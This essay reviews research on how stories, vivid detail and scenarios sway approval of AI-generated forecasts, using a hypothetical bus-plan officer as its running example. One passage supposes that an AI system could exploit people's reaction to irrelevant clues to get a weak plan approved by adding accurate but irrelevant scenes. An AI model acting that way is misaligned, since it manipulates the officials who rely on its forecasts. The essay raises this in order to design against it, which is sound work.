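Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis found no sign that fit explained the differences between experiments. It compared how far people moved towards the message on average, so it doesn't contradict Smith and Shaffer, whose main result concerns the gap between strong and weak arguments. That gap matters more for forecasts. A simulation of the bus network that lets the officer watch a queue form at the hospital might help them judge the plan, but a beautiful sunset over the river could take attention away from the queue.

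### Stories against statistics

Amina's story also differs from the three numbers in that it describes one person, while the numbers summarise the whole city. Researchers have compared these two kinds of evidence many times, mostly in messages meant to persuade, and stories have no clear overall advantage. Xu (2022) pooled 65 comparisons from 50 studies, with 13,113 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.016 between using a story and persuasiveness (a d of about 0.03), with a confidence interval that includes zero. Stories did have an advantage in health messages that promoted prevention.

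An average near zero can hide effects that depend on what researchers measure. An earlier meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. Similarly, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories in environmental messages increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on other features of the message, such as whether the figures were local.

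It's unclear which of these outcomes is closest to approving a plan. Approval resembles an intention because it is a decision to act. But intentions in health research usually concern people's own behaviour, such as getting vaccinated, whereas the bus officer is deciding for a city. An officer who has to justify the decision to colleagues may rely more on figures than someone choosing for themselves.

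The medium may also matter. *Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of stories in health messages that found a small overall effect. Audio and video stories had a significant effect on attitudes and behaviours, but printed stories did not. This suggests that a narrated simulation could be more persuasive than a written story. But a significant effect for only one medium doesn't by itself show that the two differ, and a film usually adds voices, faces and music to the plot.

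A real forecast would often include both a story and statistics, so experiments that add stories to statistics are more relevant than those that compare the two. In a randomised trial in Japan, *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients’ and Mothers’ Narratives*, mothers read about vaccinating their daughters against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Adding the story of a patient or of a patient's mother to the statistics made no significant difference to attitudes or intentions.

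In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, participants read statistics about vitamin B-12 injections. Adding a positive anecdote made no difference, but adding a negative one made people more likely to discount the statistics. If people respond to forecasts the same way, a story about one resident who loses a bus stop could lower approval of a plan more than Amina's story raises it.

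The balance of good and bad stories can affect people's choices even when they are given the statistics. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues describe an experiment by Ubel and colleagues in which every participant read that bypass surgery helps 75% of patients with angina, a kind of chest pain. Some also read testimonials from three patients who had benefited and one who hadn't, while others read one of each. More people chose surgery in the group that read three positive testimonials. An AI system that illustrated the bus plan with one winner and one loser might therefore seem fair, but could make officers less likely to approve a plan that helps nine residents for every one it harms.

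*Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most resembles a decision on a plan. Freeman and colleagues gave 1,309 people in the UK information about a fictional new drug and asked whether they would license it, on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 100 (strong approval). One group read a list of bullet points, and the other read a journalist's account of investigating the drug for a friend who had the disease. The researchers tried to include the same facts in both versions, balance benefits and risks, and avoid emotional language. They predicted that the two groups would support the drug equally.

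The story reduced average support from 63.1 to 58.4 (d = 0.18). People who read it rated the benefits about the same as the other group did but the risks higher, at 63.7 out of 100 compared with 58.8. They also remembered slightly more, answering 5.8 of 10 questions correctly compared with 5.6. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much the text was trying to persuade them, so an approver might not notice this kind of influence.

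Freeman and colleagues think a slip in the wording may be responsible. The bullet points mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story listed blindness among the serious side effects, so some people who read the bullet points may not have realised that the drug could cause blindness. But when later asked a recall question, 34% of the people who read the story answered that there had been no reports of blindness, compared with 28% of those who read the bullet points, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Freeman and colleagues also suggest that the story made the risks feel more real, and participants did rate its language as more emotional.

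The drug is fictional and its benefits and risks are roughly balanced, so there is no correct decision, and the experiment can't show which group judged better. It does show that a story can lower approval even when its writers try to be neutral.

People also judge whoever is giving the advice. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) reports five experiments in which speakers seemed warmer when they told stories and more competent when they used statistics. In one experiment, students rated the competence of a man called Dave, who was recommending a bank, at 3.65 out of 5 when he quoted customer satisfaction figures and at 3.38 when he talked about a friend's good experience. A bus officer might likewise trust an AI system's modelling less after reading about Amina. Dave was a person, however, so only experiments with narrative explanations written by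 AI can show whether people judge an AI system the same way.

### What people still believe the next day

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions immediately. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, also measured them a day later. They told 985 people about three imaginary products and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each one was positive. With no other information, the best answer was 50%. For one product, participants then got a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got a story, which gave the rating from a single review and described the reviewer's experience, such as stale fish and a rude waiter at a restaurant. For the third, they got no further information. The next day they answered again without being shown the information again.

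| | Average shift in belief at once | Average shift a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points |

The published article, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that statistics lost 73% of their influence by the next day, while stories lost 32%. The statistics had slightly more influence at first, but a day later the stories had more than twice as much, even though each story contained the rating from only one review.

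Memory seems to explain most of this. The next day, 61% of participants correctly remembered that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27% for a statistic. Among people who did remember, the effects of stories and statistics faded about equally. Graeber and colleagues argue that stories are easier to remember because they have distinctive details, while sets of figures are easy to confuse with one another. In further experiments, the gap between stories and statistics grew as the researchers increased the number of products from one to three to six. The effect of statistics lasted better when they asked people to imagine a typical review while reading the numbers.

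For a single approval, this matters only if the officer has to rely on memory. It could matter a lot if the officer reads the forecasts for six plans on Monday and votes in a committee on Tuesday. The committee could avoid the problem fairly easily by showing the figures again before the vote.

A story can also keep influencing people after they learn that it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to evaluate four imaginary companies. For each company, participants saw an analyst's positive or negative recommendation, either alone or with a story supporting it. They then learned whether the recommendation was about that company or a different one. If it was about a different company, they should have ignored it, but their estimates were still off by about 1 percentage point when they had seen only the recommendation and by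 4.2 points when they had also seen a story.

Stories with a neutral tone did not have this extra effect. In another version of the experiment, people knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, and the stories still influenced them. People were also more confident after the irrelevant stories than after the bare recommendations, although their estimates were less accurate. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them. The extra effect was 3.5 points in video and 2.4 in text, but this difference was not statistically significant.

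Something similar could happen when an AI system revises a plan. Suppose the second version of the bus plan no longer improves Amina's route. The officer may know this and still favour the plan slightly more because of her story. A shift of a few points out of 100 would rarely change a decision, but it could when a plan is close to the officer's threshold.

Rich forecasts also contain details that are true but irrelevant to whether the plan is good. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, studied such details with a story about thefts in a small town, in which participants had to estimate which of two suspects was guilty. Some clues named a suspect and were useful evidence, while others described the investigation and were equally likely to appear whoever was guilty. Participants knew all the probabilities, so the clues about the investigation should not have changed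 their estimates.

People changed their estimates after 76% of the useless clues, by an average of 14 percentage points. Another group solved the same problem with coloured balls from two urns, where white balls were the useless evidence. They changed their estimates 64% of the time, by an average of 10 points. A third group read the first group's story with each useless clue replaced by a message that there was no new information. They changed their estimates almost as often as the urn group, but by an average of only 5 points.

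Many people in the first group went back to exactly 50%, as if they had forgotten all the earlier evidence. Albertazzi and colleagues classified 37% of that group this way, compared with 22% of the urn group and 9% of the group that got the explicit messages.

Going back to 50% makes an officer less sure of a plan that the evidence supports and less doubtful about one that the evidence counts against, so it worsens discrimination without favouring approval in general. An AI system could exploit this to help get a weak plan approved, by adding accurate but irrelevant scenes after the officer had found some faults. Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch this. The third group's results suggest that a remedy is to keep the story but cut details irrelevant to the decision and state plainly when there is nothing new to report.

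## Experiments on feelings and on identified victims

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann's irrelevant stories had no extra effect when their tone was neutral, which suggests that stories influence people partly through feelings. A pleasant impression of the bus plan could make its risks look smaller, and experiments on this kind of influence have replicated fairly well. Sympathy for Amina could also outweigh the interests of thousands of residents who appear in the forecast only as a percentage. This second effect is better known, but the evidence for it is now much weaker.

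### The affect heuristic

Psychologists use "affect" for the feeling that something is good or bad. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use this feeling as a shortcut. When people judge how risky or how beneficial nuclear power is, they consult the same general feeling about it for both questions instead of working through the evidence. A person who likes nuclear power will therefore tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low.

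This would explain why people in surveys usually rate more beneficial technologies as less risky. They see vaccines and X-rays as useful and safe, and food additives as risky and not very useful. The pattern is odd because actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, since societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. Feelings could produce this pattern, but so could calculation, if people judge both risk and benefit by working out whether the benefits exceed the risks.

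To separate the two explanations, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. Some students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which should make them rely more on feelings, while the others had no time limit. The correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings for each item averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without.

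The effect was weaker when the researchers compared each student's own ratings across items. Those correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that approached but did not reach statistical significance. The time pressure was also mild. Students under it took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating, compared with about 5.5 for the others. Neither group resembles an officer who studies a bus plan for an hour, though someone who approves dozens of small plans a day might resemble them more.

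The other experiment is more relevant to forecasts. Over 200 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits, and described them as either high or low. The low-risk text about nuclear power, for example, covered its safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text contained nothing about benefits.

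This response was less common than the averages suggest. Of the 657 times a student read a text, the text changed the rating it was meant to change in only half. Within that half, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. Fewer than a quarter of all cases therefore showed both predicted changes.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment twice with the original texts and a total of 1,552 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. They preregistered both studies, recording their plans before collecting the data.

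| Content of the text | Rating the text did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held, but the text describing low benefits did not make the technologies seem riskier. This may be because people know that useless things are rarely allowed to be dangerous, or because news of low benefits arouses little feeling.

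Judged risk fell slightly after both benefit texts, so part of the 0.62 may come from rating the same thing twice. A safer measure is the difference between the randomly assigned groups. People who read about high benefits rated risk 0.48 points lower and benefit about 2.3 points higher than people who read about low benefits. Judged risk therefore fell by about 0.2 points for each extra point of judged benefit. The effect was stronger in the other direction, with judged benefit falling by about 0.6 points for each extra point of judged risk.

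Suppose the bus officer scores a plan's benefits and risks out of 10 and subtracts the risk score from the benefit score. If the same ratios apply, a forecast that makes the benefits seem one point higher raises the net score by about 1.2 points, because the risks also seem smaller, even if the forecast never mentions them. A forecast that makes the risks seem one point lower raises it by about 1.6 points. If an approval form had separate boxes for risks and benefits, the two scores would not be independent checks, because the officer would partly be recording the same impression twice.

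This could also lead an officer to reject good plans. A vivid scene of passengers stranded in the snow might make the officer doubt that the plan would shorten journeys, although the scene is irrelevant to that. The officer would then count the harm twice, once as a risk and once as a smaller benefit.

These results may not apply to rich forecasts. The texts gave people new facts, whereas a rich forecast may present the same facts more appealingly. It would have the same effect only if the richer form also made people feel better about the plan, and the experiments on vividness suggest that it usually does so only slightly. The participants also had no figures for the risks. An officer who can see that 6% of residents will live further from a stop has less need to guess from a general impression.

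It is also unclear whether feelings cause the effect. Neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendic and colleagues showed that people's feelings changed after they read the text and before they changed the other rating. Some people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". An officer might reason that planners who found such large benefits were probably careful about the risks too. That inference would sometimes be correct, but an AI system that is good at finding benefits isn't necessarily good at finding risks.

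### Helping one person or many

When a small child called Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, people sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses strong feelings, most of which disappear when the death is only a statistic. Researchers call the greater willingness to help a particular person the identifiable-victim effect.

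A famous case can't show how strong the effect usually is, because few people remember the appeals that failed. A victim like Jessica also differs from a statistic in that the public knows vivid details about her, her misfortune is certain and has already happened, and she makes up the whole group at risk. Earlier studies by Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support only for the last of these differences as an explanation of the effect. People care more about 100 deaths in a group of 100 than about 100 deaths spread across a country.

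Small and Loewenstein wanted to test identification by itself, so they revealed nothing personal about the people in need. In their laboratory experiment, students received $10 each, and half then lost it in a draw. Those who still had their money could give some to a student who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the number, and $2.12 if they were about to draw it.

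In the field experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh earned $5 for a survey and then read an appeal from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. They donated an average of $2.93 of real money if the charity had already chosen which family would get a new house, and $2.33 if it would choose later from the same list. The difference was barely statistically significant. In the laboratory experiment, the researchers assigned whole groups of students to each condition rather than individuals, so the result is less certain than one would expect from the number of students.

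The best-known experiments compared appeals about one child with appeals based on statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), one appeal had a photograph of Rokia, a girl living in poverty in Mali, and another gave figures on how many people needed help. People donated considerably more to Rokia. People who were taught about this inconsistency before donating gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell. Warning the bus officer about the emotional effect of Amina's story could likewise make the plan less attractive without making the officer care more about the other residents.

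Besides whether they identified a victim, the two appeals differed in several ways, which Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) list in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. Rokia's appeal had a picture and a story, explained how the money would help her, and concerned a child. The other appeal had bullet points and no picture, didn't explain how the money would help, and included adults. Any of these differences could have raised donations.

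Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied identification and the number of victims separately. People read about either one sick child or eight, and the treatment cost the same total either way. Some also saw names, ages and photographs. Identification increased contributions for a single child but not for the group of eight. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to a single person seeming more of a unit than a group does, which leads people to pay more attention and form stronger impressions.

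Compassion fade is the tendency to feel less and help less as the number of people in need rises. Hart and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave less to two children than to one. If this effect were reliable, a forecast about Amina alone could win more support than one about Amina and 200 other nurses, even though the second describes a larger benefit.

### Failed replications

In 2016, Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments on identified victims. The average correlation between identification and helping was 0.05, or a Cohen's d of about 0.1. An effect of that size would raise an approval rate of 50% to about 54%. The three largest studies found almost no effect, and one, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004.

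Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies and found moderate evidence of publication bias. After correcting for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002, enough to raise an approval rate of 50% by less than 0.2 percentage points. Their estimate averages results from statistical models with and without a real effect, so it depends partly on how well those models describe the bias. But the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

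Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the 2007 experiment with Rokia and found no effect. Identifying the victim explained almost none of the variation in people's responses, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was only 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this replication as the only recorded attempt.

Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments in 2019 with 2,003 Americans, and kept 1,835 of them under exclusion rules set in advance. The original had just over 100 participants. People imagined that they had just earned $5 and chose how much to give to one sick child or eight. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a significant difference to the amount, and the special effect that Kogut and Ritov had found for a single identified child did not appear. The same was true of distress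 and sympathy.

In the replication, people did offer less to children with Russian names than to children identified as American (d = 0.24) or to unidentified children (d = 0.19). A name and a face also show which group someone belongs to. Amina's story could therefore reduce support for the bus plan among officers who don't see her as one of their own, even if they would have supported the same benefit for an unnamed nurse.

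Hart and colleagues' own experiments are closer to a decision about a public plan because they measured support for policies as well as donations. In one, 924 Americans read about one poor mother, five mothers, or millions of mothers, with or without an individual example. In the other, 1,085 people read nearly identical texts about either one hungry girl or girls across Kenya, with a photograph, a map or no picture. The number of people in need had no significant effect on feelings, donations, volunteering or policy support in either experiment, and neither did the pictures in the second. The experiments were too small to rule out an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's average, but they should usually have detected one about twice as large.

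Some earlier research on policy found the opposite of the identifiable-victim effect. Hart and colleagues cite work by Iyengar in which people supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics on poverty than after a story about one poor person. This may be because people blame individuals for their own situation. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* likewise notes that identifying victims can reduce help when people see them as responsible for their problems.

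### Hypothetical money and changed materials

One defence of the original findings is that imaginary donations don't engage people's feelings. Small and Loewenstein raised this point long before the failed replications, after a follow-up survey with a hypothetical appeal found no difference in sympathy. The 2019 replication also capped gifts at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov had let people name any amount. Over a third of the people in one condition chose the maximum, which leaves less room for differences to appear.

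Hypothetical contributions can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment that the 2019 team repeated also used them. Kogut and Ritov found a similar result with real money in another study. But Hart and colleagues report that Lesner and Rasmussen tested real postal appeals and found no difference between an identified victim and statistics.

The replications also used American online workers instead of Israeli students, replaced the Israeli names with American ones, and slightly distorted the photographs. Any of these changes might have affected the results. But if the effect disappears when the names or participants change, a city has little reason to expect it in an officer reading about a bus route.

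Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) tried hard to produce the effect in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. Västfjäll had also worked on the earlier research on compassion fade. In one experiment, 1,500 people read an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Some also saw a picture of one child and wrote a description of that child on Christmas Day without a present. They felt more distress than people who read only the basic appeal, by up to one point on a 7-point scale, but they didn't offer significantly more money.

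Another experiment used material about childhood cancer that had worked in an earlier study. People who read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died felt slightly more distress than people who read general information about the hospital, but they offered less money, an average of $56 compared with $71. One possible reason is that nobody could help the girl any more. All these donations were hypothetical, which Moche and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation.

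Asking about feelings had a clearer effect than identifying a child. In the experiment on Christmas presents, people who rated their feelings before deciding on a donation offered $60 on average, compared with $46 for people who decided first. Asking officers on an approval form how they feel about a plan before they decide might also change their decisions.

### A named winner and statistical losers

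These experiments give good evidence that information about benefits can change how people judge risks, and that information about risks can change how people judge benefits. They give some evidence that identifying a person increases distress, although neither Hart and colleagues nor the 2019 team found this. They don't show that naming a person reliably makes people help more. A city therefore has no strong reason to expect the officer to approve the bus plan just because the forecast names Amina as a beneficiary.

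The experiments also asked a somewhat different question, which was how much to give to one person or many. The bus officer has to weigh a gain for Amina against longer walks for other people, who are unnamed. Amina's name could matter more here than a name does in a charity appeal, because it might affect which side of the plan the officer thinks about. But Moche and colleagues note that when people see one person and a larger group together, they usually prefer to help the group. Showing the number of people facing longer walks next to Amina's story, rather than several screens later, should make the officer less likely to overlook them.

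Even then, the officer may not give the number enough weight. In the 2019 replication, people offered about as much for one child as for eight, although the same sum would have saved them all. When Moche and colleagues asked for donations to buy presents for a kindergarten, people offered $39 on average for 20 children and $75 for 200, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a city of 300,000 residents, the 6% who end up further from a stop are 18,000 people, and an officer might react in much the same way to 1,800.

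Asking first about one person or a small group may help people take the number affected into account. Moche and colleagues asked some people what they would give to one child, or to five, before asking about the whole kindergarten. These people offered $63 for 20 children and $204 for 200, so the number mattered much more, though a few very large offers make the averages imprecise. The bus forecast could include similar questions for the officer about losses, first about how much an extra 500 metres matters to one elderly resident, and then about all 18,000 people who would have to walk further.

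## Experiments on detailed scenarios and judged probability

An officer who has weighed Amina's gain against longer walks for 18,000 people still has to judge whether the plan will work. Detail can mislead the officer even if it arouses no sympathy. Each claim added to a forecast could turn out to be false, so the longer forecast can't be more likely to come true in full than the original. But the added claims can make it easier to see how the outcome would come about, and people often find the longer forecast more believable.

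Suppose the bus plan works only if ten things happen: the council passes the new fares, the drivers accept the new shifts, the contractor finishes the shelters on time, and so on. Each has a 95% chance, and none depends on the others. The chance that all ten happen is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success. An officer who checked each step separately would find it fairly safe, yet the plan would fail about 40% of the time. With 20 such steps, it would succeed only 36% of the time. For a ten-step plan to succeed 90% of the time, each step would need about a 99% chance of success.

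Real steps are rarely independent. A well-run transport department makes all ten more likely to succeed, so successes tend to occur together, and the chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, where no two steps ever fail together, that chance is 50%.

The arithmetic also applies only to things the plan needs in order to work. If Amina gets home after her son has left for school, her story is wrong, but the new network may still run well. Adding her story doesn't make the plan less likely to work, but the officer would be wrong to think it makes the plan more likely to work.

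In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people overrated chains of likely steps. Most chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time (a 48% chance), rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). A plan that needs every step to succeed is like the seven red marbles in a row, and its failure is like getting at least one red marble in seven tries, because a single unlikely mishap is enough.

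### Forecasters who rated a scenario above its outcome

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes many problems in which people broke it. In the most famous one, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This mistake is known as the conjunction fallacy, and it is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students had judged how well each description matched Linda instead of how likely it was.

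Another set of experiments is closer to the officer's task. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood.

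| Outcome | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate for the cause and the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

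The averages are geometric means, which a few very high estimates can't dominate. The forecasters judged the invasion and the break together to be more than three times as likely as the break, although the break could also have happened without an invasion. The effect was smaller for oil. Tversky and Kahneman suggest this is because people who read about a large drop in consumption think of high prices anyway.

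Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The bus officer usually sees only one version too. The results also don't show which group was further from the truth. People who read only about the break may not have thought of an invasion. If so, the scenario reminded the other group of a real possibility, and the estimate made without it was too low. A sparse summary can mislead in the same way. All these events were also very unlikely, so their judged probability could triple, which is impossible for a plan that officers already think is 80% likely to work.

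Added detail seems to raise a scenario's judged probability only when it has a causal link to the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more likely that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Another group was asked about one man's heart attack and a second, unrelated man's age, and only 29% made the corresponding mistake. A forecast that explains why journeys will get faster should therefore gain more credibility than one that adds the colour of the buses.

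Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the fallacy. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, on average 91% judged a rare symptom combined with a common one more likely than the rare symptom alone. Training in statistics helped somewhat. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy about Linda when they rated both statements.

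### What people think the question means

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that many people had given a sensible answer to a different question, because "probable" can mean plausible or credible in everyday language. People normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Linda's description is relevant to whether a claim about her is plausible, but people don't need it to compare the mathematical probabilities of the two statements.

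To see how people understood "probability", Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the word to someone who didn't know it. Fifteen of the 18 had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical meaning. They then asked other students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When they instead asked for the "probability" that a woman picked at random from the 200 fitted each description, 16 of 24 students broke the rule.

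The objection applies less to the forecasters, because they answered on a percentage scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. It still matters for the design of approval forms. An officer asked "How likely is this plan to succeed?" might answer partly based on how much sense the plan makes. The question "Out of 100 plans like this one, how many would succeed?" is harder to misread.

Tversky and Kahneman had also found that students made fewer errors when asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of students. This share fell to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many were over 55 before estimating how many fitted both.

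But all these students saw both the broad description and the narrow one. Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about whether counting would help people who saw only one, so they designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, one group estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and other groups estimated how many were both bank tellers and feminists. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who was either one, so the experiments also included clearer phrases.

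In the first experiment, participants also judged an unrelated occupation. They estimated that 25 of the 100 women were bank tellers, but that 40 were "bank tellers and feminists" and 35 were "bank tellers who are feminists". Without the unrelated occupation, the effect of higher estimates for the combined group remained for the ambiguous phrase "bank tellers and feminists" and disappeared for the clearer ones, as Hertwig had expected. It returned for "bank tellers and are feminists" when participants also had to rank five other groups, as Kahneman had expected. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about how to interpret the results.

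A much larger replication supports Kahneman's position on Linda. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered study of 1,032 people, who were not asked to judge unrelated groups. On average, they estimated 10 bank tellers out of 100, but 19 "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 "bank tellers and are feminists", a d of about 0.5 for both. The choice of phrase made no difference. The effect did not appear for a second character, a rebellious artist's son called James, for whom people estimated slightly fewer "Republicans and artists" than Republicans.

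The conjunction effect is real, but it depends on the material. The evidence here comes from personality sketches, so it bears only indirectly on chains of events. Counting questions seem to help most when people can compare the detailed version with the plain one, and an officer who gets only a rich forecast can't do that. An approval form could let the officer compare the two by asking first how likely journeys are to get shorter for any reason, and then how likely the whole scenario is.

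### Imagining and explaining an outcome

A scenario may also raise judged probability because it makes people picture the outcome. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. Of 97 students, some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. Those who imagined Carter's victory rated it more likely than did those who imagined Ford's. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, explaining the outcome as well as imagining it had no further effect.

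Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter went on to measure a real decision in 1982. They visited homeowners in Arizona who would soon be offered cable television. Some heard a description of its advantages, and others heard a similar description that asked them to imagine enjoying those advantages. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. This effect is much larger than most experiments on vividness found. But the study was small, the homeowners were deciding only for themselves, and imagining the programmes may have made them more attractive without making anything seem more probable.

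In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments of this kind and proposed that people imagine or explain an outcome by temporarily assuming that it will happen and asking how well it fits what they know. While they do this, they see the problem differently, interpret evidence in the outcome's favour, look for more supporting evidence and pay less attention to the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should therefore raise their confidence in it. Touring a simulation of the new bus network seems to be such a task, because the officer spends the whole tour in a city where the plan has gone ahead and worked.

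Trying to imagine an outcome that is hard to picture may make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues studied this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), using an invented disease. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with only reading about the symptoms, imagining the familiar ones made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the vague ones made them think it less likely.

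These are mostly small studies from the 1970s and 1980s and are weaker evidence than the preregistered work on Linda. If their results hold for forecasts, they would matter most for plans whose benefits are easier to picture than their risks. For example, a faster bus ride is much easier to imagine than a dispute over drivers' pensions that delays the whole project by a year, and an officer who tries and fails to picture the dispute may conclude that it won't happen. A simulation could correct this by showing the delay, if someone chooses to include it.

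### Support theory

Scenarios join events with "and". Forecasts also describe outcomes that can happen in several ways, which join events with "or", and here detail changes judgments by a different route. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge such probabilities as follows:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

P(A, B) is the judged probability that A is true rather than B. The function s gives support, which is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. If A covers two cases, A₁ and A₂, a later version of the theory holds that:

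s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the cases, or "unpacking" A, can therefore raise its support. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives two possible reasons: the list may remind people of forgotten cases, and it makes the ones they remembered more prominent.

Suppose the officer gives "the plan works" a support of 6 and "the plan fails" a support of 4. The judged chance of success is then 6/10, or 60%. If the forecast replaces "fails" with "fails because of a driver shortage, late shelters, a software fault or anything else", and this raises the support for failure to 6, the judged chance of success drops to 6/12, or 50%. If the forecast instead lists several ways for the plan to succeed, and this raises the support for success from 6 to 9, the judged chance rises to 9/13, or about 69%. The plan and the officer's knowledge of the city could be the same in all three cases.

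Tversky and Koehler's experiments supported the theory. In one, students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. An officer who rated each risk of a plan separately and added the numbers could likewise be too pessimistic.

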